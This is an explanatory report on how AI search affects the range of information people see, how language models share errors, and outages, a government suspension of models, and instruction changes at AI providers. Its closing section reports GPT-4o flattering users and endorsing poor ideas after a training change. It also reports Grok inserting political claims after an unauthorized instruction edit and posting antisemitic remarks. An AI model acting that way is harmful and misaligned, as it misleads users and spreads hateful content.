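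AI search can select different sources from ordinary search without selecting a narrower range. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries through Google's ordinary search, its AI Overviews and its Gemini model in December 2025. All three returned about nine sources per query on average, but the lists for any one query had little in common, with Jaccard scores between 0.11 and 0.18. In a smaller test, Google's ordinary results overlapped even less with Bing's than with either AI system's sources, so people who switched between ordinary search engines also got very different pages.

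The AI systems also used less popular sites. Google's first link went to one of the web's 1,000 most popular sites for 53 percent of queries, while the first source was that popular for only 40 percent of queries in AI Overviews and 33 percent in Gemini. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, similarly found that 27 percent of the sites used by AI Overviews did not appear among Google's first 100 links. But the five AI systems they tested covered no more of the concepts relevant to a query (71 to 78 percent) than the titles and short excerpts on Google's first page did (78 percent).

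Some of the differences come from companies' policies. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, CNN, Reuters and the *New York Times*, all of which block the crawler Google uses for Gemini. A Gemini user asking about a pension reform would have no way of knowing that these newsrooms' reports were missing. AI Overviews also cited Google's own sites, including YouTube, more often than ordinary Google results did. This resembles the favoritism the European Commission found in Google's shopping results, although a video may be the best source for some questions.

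Counting the sites an answer cites can also overstate how much independent information it contains. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) identified several sites whose cited pages all appeared to be AI-generated. Citing three such sites may add no independent reporting to an answer.

### Less hedging, and sources that contribute little

Huang and colleagues counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps", which made up 2.5 percent of the words in GPT-4o-mini's answers without search, 1.5 percent in its answers with search, and 1.0 percent in AI Overviews. The paper's headline figure, that search reduces hedging by up to 60 percent, comes from the drop from 2.5 to 1.0 percent.

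That figure compares an OpenAI model with a Google system built on a different model, so it mixes the effect of search with the other differences between them. The 40 percent drop within GPT-4o-mini is the fairer measure. Neither figure is based on comparing the answers with the web pages they cite, so neither shows that a system removed doubts stated in its sources. Looking up a fact such as a date also reduces the need for words like "perhaps". The effect varies between systems, and tentative words made up 2.2 percent of Perplexity's answers.

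Search made answers somewhat more assertive on balance. It reduced hedging, and it also reduced words of certainty such as "always" and "never", though by a smaller proportion. Huang and colleagues say instead that search preserved the language of confidence. GPT-4o-mini's answers without search had 39 words of certainty for every 100 tentative words, while the answers of both search systems had 49.

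To test how faithful answers were to their cited sources, Huang and colleagues split the answers to 1,100 questions per system into single factual claims. A language model then judged how well passages from each cited source supported each claim. In AI Overviews, pages from social media and forums scored 22 percentage points below the average for sources in the same answer, while Wikipedia pages scored 5 points above it. A reader who sees Reddit among the citations may overestimate how much ordinary people's experiences shaped the answer.

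The scoring method exaggerates some of these gaps. It rates each source by its best-matching passage, which favors long pages because they have more passages that could match. When Huang and colleagues used the average passage instead on part of the data, the deficit of short pages in AI Overviews shrank from 22 points to 1. Forum pages are often short, so their deficit may be partly an artifact too. The score also does not account for whether a source contributed little because it was irrelevant or wrong.

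The study has other limits. The questions date from around 2018, GPT-4o-mini is a small model that newer ones have long outperformed, and Huang and colleagues did not study how readers react.

### One answer where the links disagree

The clearest sign of narrowing is in the range of viewpoints people see. Kirsten and colleagues used questions that could be answered only with yes, no or mixed, and labeled each AI answer and each of Google's first ten links accordingly. All ten links had the same label for only 16 percent of the questions, so someone who scanned the results could see some disagreement on most pages. The AI systems gave a single answer each time, and about three-quarters of those answers were a plain yes or no.

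People sometimes need a single answer. When they ask whether two Spanish provinces share a border, ten links that disagree are a nuisance. The labels for ordinary search results are also based on titles and short excerpts, which may make pages seem to disagree more than they do. But the question of whether a pension reform is fair has no settled answer, so the disagreement is part of the information.

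Grossman and colleagues included 1,000 debate questions, such as whether the military should use robots. A third of the AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6 percent of Gemini's answers. Some went on to present both sides. Google makes both products and builds AI Overviews on a similar Gemini model, so the gap probably reflects how it designed or instructed each one. The opening may matter a good deal if readers stop there. In experiments by Epstein and colleagues, people who saw a biased answer box opened fewer search results.

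AI search systems can give different answers when a question is repeated. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their yes-or-no questions after five minutes, 9 to 27 percent of the answers changed category, depending on the system, even with randomness turned down as far as each system allowed. AI Overviews first denied and then affirmed that the province of Soria borders Navarre. *Ask Again* (2026) also found that answers and cited sites vary when someone repeats a question. This variation makes it less likely that everyone gets the same wrong answer, but it does little to help an individual, who sees one answer and has no sign that another was almost as likely.

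### Topics that models leave out

Huang and colleagues could examine only what the systems cited and wrote. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, tried to measure what models leave out. They used eight families of open models and compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with post-trained versions. They asked each model for the best way to address climate change, using 64 wordings of the question and repeating each one 50 times. Including five other models, they collected 92,800 answers and sorted them into 48 topics.

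Post-training made renewable energy far more common in the answers, and made social and political change, alternative economic systems and nuclear power less common. Peter and colleagues report that renewable energy was almost 50 times "more likely" to appear in answers from large post-trained models than in those from smaller base models. This is a ratio of odds, not of how often the topic appears. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 10 percent of its answers, the odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 45 gives 5 to 1, or 83 percent of answers, which is about eight times as often.

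On poverty and homelessness, post-training similarly made models mention universal basic income and job retraining more often, and rental and pension reforms less often.

Because these shifts occurred across model families, someone who asks a second assistant may find the same topics missing. Low-cost models from leading developers, such as Claude Haiku and GPT-5-Nano, mostly followed the same pattern. They mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing more than the open post-trained models did, but left out social and economic alternatives even more consistently.

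The design made a narrow result likely because many prompts asked for one "best" and "concrete" solution in a single sentence, which favors a well-known technology over a change in the economic system. A user who asked for a range of options might have received a longer list. Asking the leading models to brainstorm diverse solutions first restored some of the missing topics, but only to a limited extent. ClimateGPT, a model specialized in climate questions, stayed closer to the range of the base models.

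The models also had no access to web search, and almost nobody gets climate information from a base model. The results therefore show what post-training changed, but not whether people see fewer topics than they did with a search engine. Peter and colleagues cite more direct evidence from earlier research, in which 27 models produced a narrower set of claims than basic web searches.

### A newspaper experiment that found more breadth

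*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines what readers did when they got AI answers, using an experiment that *The Washington Post* ran on its website from October 1 to November 7, 2024. The newspaper assigned 37,561 readers to one of two groups when they first searched the site, and it says the assignment was random. One group got the usual list of articles, and the other got the same kind of list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. Both groups searched the same archive.

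Lee and colleagues sorted the articles into 58 topics. They defined *shared information* as the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the group without AI answers. Readers with AI answers consumed 69 percent more shared information per person.

Their consumption also covered a wider range of topics. Lee and colleagues measured this with the *effective number of topics*, which is four if a reader divides her attention equally among four topics and lower if she favors one of them. It rose from 4.58 to 5.55. The ten most popular topics fell from 40.7 to 36.7 percent of the average reader's consumption. Readers could have more in common and still range more widely because their total consumption grew. Consumption of the 14 shared topics rose, but consumption of other topics rose even more, by 95 percent.

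The size of these gains depends on how much weight each AI answer gets. Lee and colleagues counted each displayed answer, read or not, as equal to one opened article. They also inferred an answer's topics from the articles it cited, so an answer based on five articles about different subjects counts as very broad. AI answers supplied 98 percent of the increase in shared information, but they averaged about 120 words, roughly a tenth the length of an opened article. The total text in opened articles and displayed answers rose by only 14 percent.

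The gain in shared information drops from 69 percent to about 35 percent if each answer counts as half an article, and to about 8 percent if it counts as a tenth. A tenth may be too low, since a good summary can convey the main point of a long article in a few sentences.

Among opened articles, the effective number of topics was 4.58 without AI answers and 4.61 with them, a difference that chance could explain. The proportion of readers who opened an article on a shared topic fell slightly, from 36.9 to 35.1 percent. So the experiment offers little evidence that AI answers broadened what individuals chose to read, and none that they narrowed it. Readers with AI answers opened about 5 percent more articles, and their choices leaned slightly toward less popular topics.

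The answers also didn't make readers more likely to leave. About 21 percent of searches ended the visit in both groups, and readers searched again after 22 percent of searches with the AI feature, compared with 10 percent without it. On Google, people seem more likely to stop browsing when they see an AI summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people ended their browsing session on 26 percent of pages with an AI Overview and 16 percent of pages without one. As with Pew's click figures, the summaries may not explain the whole difference.

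### How both findings can hold

Lee and colleagues measured topics within one publisher's archive, so a reader could learn about more subjects while getting only the *Post*'s account of each. They caution that a broader range of topics can still come mostly from a few publishers. They also didn't check whether the answers favored one side or left out qualifications. Huang and colleagues measured sources and wording on the open web, but they kept the questions fixed, so their study could not show whether people ask more questions when asking becomes easier.

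Suppose the bookkeeper used to look into four topics a week and saw ten links for each. She now asks an assistant about six topics a week, and each answer cites three sources. She looks into 50% more topics, but the number of sources she sees has fallen from 40 to 18. Researchers would conclude that AI search broadened her information if they counted topics, but narrowed it if they counted sources.

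The *Post*'s readers also still had the full list of search results below the AI answer, and 32 percent of their searches led straight to an article from that list. Someone who asks a general assistant in its own app usually gets an answer and a few citations, with no ranked list underneath. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about adding an AI answer to search than about replacing search with one.

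Huang and colleagues use the term "answer bubbles" for the possibility that different systems answer the same question differently. This is almost the opposite of everyone hearing the same account. If half the public uses a system that favors encyclopedias and the other half uses one that favors forums, each person may see a narrow selection of sources while the public as a whole sees a wide one. If everyone then moves to the first system, the public loses that variety, even though the system's answers are no narrower than before.

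How much variety rival systems offer depends on the subject. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that when AI search systems were asked to compare little-known entities, they relied heavily on the same few sources. A user who asks a second system about an obscure printer brand may therefore get information from the same pages.

The increase in shared information gives people more subjects in common to discuss, which Lee and colleagues see as a benefit, but it would also expose more people to the same slanted answer. We can't determine from the experiment which effect would matter more, because it measured the answers' topics but not their claims.

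### Replacing the menu or adding to it

Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, directly compared replacing conventional search with AI chat and adding chat to it. They asked 362 residents of New York and New Jersey to pick a live event from about 4,000 in New York City. Some participants used a conventional page with a search box and menus for the date and type of event, some used only an AI chat, and others had both. One participant in 20 received a prize, which could be a ticket to the chosen event, so people had a reason to choose well and to report honestly how much they valued it.

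| | Menus only | Chat only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value placed on the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Average search time, in minutes | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |
| Satisfaction with the event, from 1 to 7 | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |
| Types of event searched, out of three | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Searches for things not in the catalog | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.36 |

People with only the chat took longest and were least satisfied. They valued their choice significantly less than people who had both tools, but the difference between chat alone and menus alone could have been chance. After adjusting for other factors, Allu and Kagan estimate that people who began with no particular event in mind valued their choice about $16 less with chat alone than with menus alone, and $21 less than with both. People looking for a specific artist or team did about equally well in all three conditions.

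The menu showed people that the catalog contained music, sports, and arts and theater. Chat users had to guess, and most searched only one of these types. One person asked for "food related events", which the catalog didn't have. The AI had access to the same events as the menus, so the narrowing came from what people thought to ask for. In the omissions that Peter and colleagues measured, by contrast, the missing topics depended on the model.

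People using chat also spent 37 percent of their session writing requests and waiting for replies, compared with about 3 percent for people using menus. Chat users more often picked one of the first ten events they saw, and people who did so valued their choice less. Allu and Kagan warn that picking early may not cause the lower valuation, since someone might pick an early result because the rest of the list is poor.

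The chat's results were statistically indistinguishable across GPT-4.1-mini and the more advanced GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. However, the models only worded the replies, and the same retrieval system always chose the events. The experiment therefore did not test how a more capable assistant would do if it could plan its own searches or ask what kind of evening the person wanted.

People with both tools did about as well as people with menus alone, and 51 percent of them never typed anything into the chat, so their good results do not show that chat improved their search. Adding chat was nearly harmless partly because people could ignore it, just as the *Post*'s readers could scroll past the AI answer. Allu and Kagan did not test a chat that began by listing the available types of event, which might have given people much of what the menu did.

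## Measurements of shared error between AI models

Rival AI search systems often cite different sites but may still make the same mistakes. To find out how often this happens, researchers have given many models the same questions and compared their errors. The models mostly answered from their training, without searching the web.

### Why researchers compare wrong answers

Two fully independent assistants can agree more often as they become more accurate, because each question has one right answer. If each answers 60 percent of questions correctly, both are right on 36 percent. If each improves to 90 percent, both are right on 81 percent.

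Researchers look at the questions that both models get wrong. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, separate how often two models fail together from how often they give the same wrong answer when they do. The difference matters because a user who compares two wrong answers can see that something is wrong if they differ, but not if they match.

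### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on a leaderboard run by the AI platform Hugging Face and 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. On Helm, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched 33 percent of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, such pairs matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

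Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even after accounting for shared companies and designs. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, comparing each model only with similarly capable ones from other developers. A better assistant makes fewer mistakes, but checking its answers against a rival's may be less likely to reveal the ones that remain.

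Some pairs of models often gave the same wrong answers for no obvious reason. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

The 33 percent baseline is probably too low, because it assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. Suppose a model that gets a question wrong chooses one option 80 percent of the time and each of the other two 10 percent of the time. Two independent models would then match on 66 percent of the questions they both got wrong (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). Some models also favor particular answer positions. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) reports that one small model answered "A" in 81 percent of its replies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) therefore replaces the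 33 percent baseline with one built from each model's own pattern of wrong answers. GPT and Claude models still seemed to share some confident errors, but the test used only 46 questions.

Errors in the answer key can also look like shared mistakes by the models. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that on several benchmarks, mislabeled or badly written questions outnumber the errors of the best models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found answer-key errors in MMLU-Pro, one of the two tests that Goel and colleagues used.

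Faulty answer keys could create part of the trend with accuracy. Suppose a test has the wrong key for 30 questions, and two pairs of models, one weaker and one stronger, give the true answer to all of them. The test marks these answers as shared errors. The weaker pair also makes 90 real joint mistakes and matches on 30 of them by chance, so it appears to agree on 60 of 120 errors, or 50 percent. The stronger pair makes only 9 real joint mistakes and matches on 3, so it appears to agree on 33 of 39, or 85 percent. The stronger pair looks much more alike even though its real mistakes are just as independent. Nobody has shown how much of the measured trend comes from faulty keys.

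To test how shared judgments could affect job applicants, Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate real résumés against job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the quarter of applicants its model rated highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got no interview.

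If every firm had used the same model, 75 percent of applicants would have got no interview, so using different models helped a great deal. Some of the 20 percent may also have been poor matches for the job. In a second simulation, where each firm had one job to fill, hired applicants got jobs they liked better when all firms shared a model, as Peng and Garg's theory predicts.

### What several models' opinions are worth

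The effective-number formula turns a correlation between errors into an equivalent number of independent opinions. Three 2026 papers measured such correlations on different tasks: Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* by Begin, Gho and colleagues.

| Study | Task | Sources consulted | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
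|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | Forecast whether an event will happen | 3 models from 3 companies | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Kohli | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Begin and colleagues | Pick the true answer from two | 10 copies of one model | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Begin and colleagues | Same task | 10 models, at the correlation between families | 0.40 | 2.2 |

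Spiro asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between their errors was 0.77. The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, but the correlation was 0.78 without the questions where this seemed likely. Spiro says the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent models, but the standard formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or 1.18.

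The 0.77 correlation overstates how much bias the models share, because Spiro defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two people with no knowledge who always forecast about 50 percent will both be about 50 points too high when the event doesn't happen and 50 points too low when it does. Their errors will correlate almost perfectly without any common bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias.

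Spiro then examined whether such errors had spread to people on Metaculus, a forecasting site. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the site's combined forecasts later moved toward the models' forecasts. But the combined forecasts also moved toward the true outcomes, and after accounting for this, Spiro detected no influence from the models.

This null result is weak evidence that people were unaffected. The study had 23 percent power, so it would have detected an effect of the estimated size less than one time in four. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the models'. Spiro also compared the later human forecasts, which date from as early as February 2023, with those of newer models that nobody could have consulted then.

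In Kohli's study, nine human annotators were worth 4 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, while nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. The comparison somewhat favors people, since Kohli defined the correct answer as the majority view of 100 human annotators. On one dataset, when all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong.

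Begin and colleagues had copies of a small Llama model trade in a simulated prediction market, where the price of a bet combines the traders' beliefs. Ten copies reached 67.6 percent accuracy, compared with 70.2 percent for one copy alone, and using up to 40 copies didn't help. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions rather than real forecasts, so the errors may have been more alike than usual.

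*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on 305 multiple-choice questions written and reviewed by people with legal training. The models' majority vote scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often missed the right answer because the models that failed usually chose the same wrong option.

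Whether voting helps depends on what a user would do otherwise. Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not help, but the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten points above their average of 0.746. Someone who did not know which model was best would have gained from it. The gain would have been much larger if the models had made errors independently. Fifteen such models, each right three times in four, would produce a correct majority about 98 percent of the time.

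### What a different company adds

A person choosing a second assistant has to weigh its independence against its accuracy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If two checkers accept shares *p* and *q* of all false claims, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the share that both accept is

*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

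The first term is what independent checkers would both accept, and the second is the extra caused by correlation.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five sets of true and false claims. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. If two checkers each accept 10 percent of false claims, 4.2 percent of false claims get past both at the higher correlation and 3.3 percent at the lower one. If the second checker is from the same family but accepts only 5 percent of false claims, 2.9 percent get past both.

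Mixing model families had a small and inconsistent benefit. With one type of classifier, it lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, but with another type it raised the share from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent. A rival company's assistant may therefore be a good check mostly because it is accurate, and a less accurate one may be a worse check than another model from the first company.

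### Questions that every model gets wrong

Error correlations between pairs of models may not show how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models answer four questions. All three get the first question wrong, and each gets a different one of the other three wrong. Each model is then wrong half the time, and each pair is wrong together on one question in four, as expected if their errors were independent. But all three are also wrong together on one question in four, twice the rate expected for independent models.

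Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar excess among 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 percent), while a statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.3 percent. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3 to 8 percent, and a few faulty answer keys would noticeably change the measured rate.

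When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, all the models tested failed together on 12.7 percent of them, a larger share than when the questions were multiple-choice. A model that doesn't know the answer can still guess the right option, and in a large group at least one usually will. Multiple-choice tests may therefore underestimate how often assistants fail together on the open-ended questions people ask.

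Commercial AI systems failed on the same inputs even before chatbots became common. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined services from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM that recognized speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. On one set of spoken commands, three services had error rates of 22, 26 and 47 percent. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7 percent of recordings, but all three failed on 12.9 percent.

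When one service improved, it rarely helped the people whom every service had failed. Cases that every service got wrong made up 27 percent of the errors a service could have fixed but only about 10 percent of those it did fix. In one year, Amazon's sentiment service corrected its classifications of 78 texts that every service had misclassified, but it began to misclassify 78 others that its rivals also misclassified.

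Toups and colleagues also compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions. The dermatologists' results were more alike than the models', so human second opinions are not always more independent. But on the darkest skin, both models failed on the same photograph 8.2 percentage points more often than expected if their errors were independent. On the lightest skin, they did so slightly less often than expected. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. A patient with dark skin would therefore have gained less from consulting a second model.

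### Why models err alike

Models may fail together because some cases are hard for everyone. Toups and colleagues found that the services failed together more often on faces whose expressions people disagreed about, and the dermatology models' errors looked independent on lesions that both doctors had judged correctly. However, the services also failed together on some faces that people found easy. Difficulty explained even less in Kohli's study. On one dataset, the nine models' vote was 22 points less accurate than it would have been if their errors were independent, and Kohli attributes only 7 to 14 percent of that gap to difficulty, as measured by human disagreement.

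Shared training data is another likely cause, since large models all learn from much of the same internet. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's launch, human forecasters were overoptimistic about roughly the same subjects as the models, which may have learned the bias from what people wrote. But the comparison covers only five subject categories. Companies also disclose too little about their training data for outsiders to test this explanation directly on commercial models.

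Begin and colleagues present preference training as the main cause of the similarity they measured. In this stage, developers adjust a model toward answers that people or other models have rated highly. They compared one open model before and after this training, and the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. This is good evidence that preference training makes one model's answers more uniform, but it doesn't show that the training makes different companies' models alike, because both measurements compared copies of a single model.

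Models may also answer more alike as they approach the same maximum accuracy. In the Colombian test, models grouped by ability more than by company, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, this comparison included correct answers, which strong models share more of anyway.

Tieman and Markou examined whether the way models construct their answers could explain their shared errors. They collected 38 models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts and measured the structure each pair of models shared by how much smaller their replies compressed together than separately. The more structure two models' replies shared, the more often those models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Similarity of meaning did not predict these shared errors once they accounted for structure. The association with structure was modest, and similar data or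 training could produce the shared structure.

The cause of shared errors affects which remedy could work, though the harm to a patient whose lesion every model misreads is the same either way. Using models with more varied training could help if the errors come from shared training, but it will help little if the questions are inherently hard.

### One model across different tasks

All these studies compare several models on the same questions. They test whether a rival model provides an independent check, but not whether one assistant's errors on a person's tax, shopping and health questions occur together. Models could share many errors on tax questions even if making a tax mistake did not make the same model any more or less likely to misread a rash.

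Bommasani and colleagues came closest to testing how shared error affects a single person, by measuring whether models for separate prediction tasks failed on the same people. In one experiment, they trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Failures on the two tasks overlapped most when they trained the models from scratch on those photographs alone, and less when they built both on a shared foundation model. They suggest that the foundation model's much broader training data kept the systems from learning quirks of the small photo collection. Sharing a general model might therefore reduce some overlaps between tasks, although the experiment used separate classifiers rather than one assistant doing both tasks.

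Ali tested whether one language model's mistakes on different questions tend to occur together. Small open models made 30 to 100 passes through the same sets of questions. When each answer was an independent random draw, Ali found no sign that mistakes on different questions clustered in the same pass. Mistakes did cluster when all the questions in a pass used the same random numbers or the same worked examples in the prompt. In one case, the model had copied the answer letters from the examples.

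An assistant's stored notes and standing instructions might link errors in unrelated requests in the same way, though Ali did not test this. The test also can't detect a permanent gap in knowledge. If a model always misreads a tax rule, it makes that mistake on every pass, so there is no variation to link with other mistakes. In Ali's simulations, the test usually missed links among only nine questions, which is about the number of tasks the bookkeeper gives her assistant in a day.

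## Incidents: outages, withdrawn models and changed instructions

Rival assistants with unrelated models can still fail together, because they also need servers, suppliers and legal permission to operate. A single edit to a provider's instructions can change how its assistant answers every kind of request. Several such cases since 2025 are well documented, often by the companies involved.

### Outages and shared suppliers

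On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic between websites and their visitors, disrupted ChatGPT and reportedly Claude. About 20 percent of the world's websites use Cloudflare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025).

According to Cloudflare (2025), its engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC. The database then began adding duplicate entries to a file that helps Cloudflare recognize automated visitors. Cloudflare's software had room for only 200 entries and crashed when it received more. The crashes spread quickly because Cloudflare sends a new copy of the file to its whole network every few minutes.

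An automated test detected the problem at 11:31. The engineers first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, happened to go down at the same time. They restored an older copy of the file, and most traffic was flowing by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06. A bookkeeper who switched from ChatGPT to Claude that day may have found both unavailable, even if the two models make different errors.

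A supplier's failure can also interrupt several of one provider's products. Between 7:44 a.m. and 2:26 p.m. Pacific time on July 23, 2026, some users got errors in ChatGPT, Codex and file-handling functions. OpenAI (2026) traced the errors to an infrastructure supplier whose maintenance system extended routine work to the wrong network devices, cutting off traffic in one region. After a partial recovery, the supplier's automatic defenses against attacks blocked more traffic. Like the common fault in the eight-task calculation, this one affected several functions at once, but only some requests failed.

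On the morning of September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, all had trouble. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the problems began at about 6:23 a.m. Pacific time for Claude, about 6:30 for Grok and 7:43 for ChatGPT. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its computing center in Memphis and apologized to its "compute partners", Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue, and OpenAI blamed a routing error that it fixed in about half an hour.

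Claude and Grok may have failed for the same reason. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* mentions a deal to rent out all the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which would mean Claude runs partly on a rival's machines. Some people also guessed that users switching from Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT, which would link the failures without shared equipment. OpenAI's explanation does not mention a surge in users, and nobody has confirmed a common cause.

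Coincidence is a more plausible explanation than it sounds for all three going down at once, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called unusual. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) compiled a registry of outages at 30 technology companies from January 2025 to October 2026, about 16,000 hours. Anthropic had about 838 hours of disruption and OpenAI about 887, counting only disruptions to developers' services that lasted between 1 and 24 hours. If the two companies' disruptions were independent, they would overlap for about 838 × 887/16,000, or 46 hours.

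All three would overlap much less often. Wu groups Grok's maker with five other companies that together had 575 hours of disruption. Even if Grok accounted for all 575 hours, chance would produce less than two hours of three-way overlap over the whole period. The three outages on September 3 overlapped for at least 34 minutes. The estimate is rough because many disruptions were partial and the count leaves out short ones, but the timing alone is weak evidence of a common cause.

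### A government order

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it had received an export-control order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that day. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models inside or outside the United States. Anthropic said it had to shut out Americans too to comply. Its other models stayed available.

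Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It considered the reported weakness minor and objected to recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order, so outsiders could not easily judge.

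*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that the government let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again in late June, and that Anthropic announced on June 30 that the government had lifted the controls. Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 worldwide by July 1, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

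The withdrawal lasted almost three weeks, far longer than any outage above, and engineers could do nothing to shorten it. A bookkeeper in Lisbon could lose her assistant's best model because of a decision in Washington about software security. She could still use an older Claude model or a rival's, so the harm depended on how much of her work needed the withdrawn one. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare argued that government actions of this kind had created a licensing system in practice. If that is right, the number of separate companies matters less than it appears, because one government can restrict several of them.

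### How one edit reaches every conversation

A language model does not keep its instructions from one message to the next, so the provider's servers send them again with every message. If the provider edits the stored instructions, the next answer in any conversation can change, even one already under way. Replacing the model has a similar effect, since the provider can send requests to a new version under the old name. People can often decline an update to a program on their own computer, but the provider of an online assistant usually moves users to the new version without asking.

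On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. ChatGPT then began to flatter people, endorse poor ideas and encourage their anger or doubts. Users complained and posted examples. OpenAI edited the standing instructions on the night of April 27 to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

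In its published explanation, OpenAI said it had combined several changes that each looked useful alone. One was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. Results from the usual tests and from a trial with a small share of users looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it. The flattery could affect answers about a business plan, a medical worry or a family quarrel, so asking ChatGPT about more subjects would not have protected anyone.

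xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, had two failures in 2025 that came from instructions. On May 14, someone edited the instructions of the Grok account that answers people on the social network X. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated things such as baseball. Users noticed within hours. xAI said that the edit was unauthorized, that it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process. It began publishing Grok's instructions afterwards.

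The second failure followed a change xAI made itself. On July 7 it updated the software around the model, which brought back old instructions telling Grok not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. The next day Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI said the faulty version was active for 16 hours and that the underlying model was not the cause. The *New York Times* also tested Grok and found that its answers to many ordinary policy questions had moved to the right after instruction changes that July.

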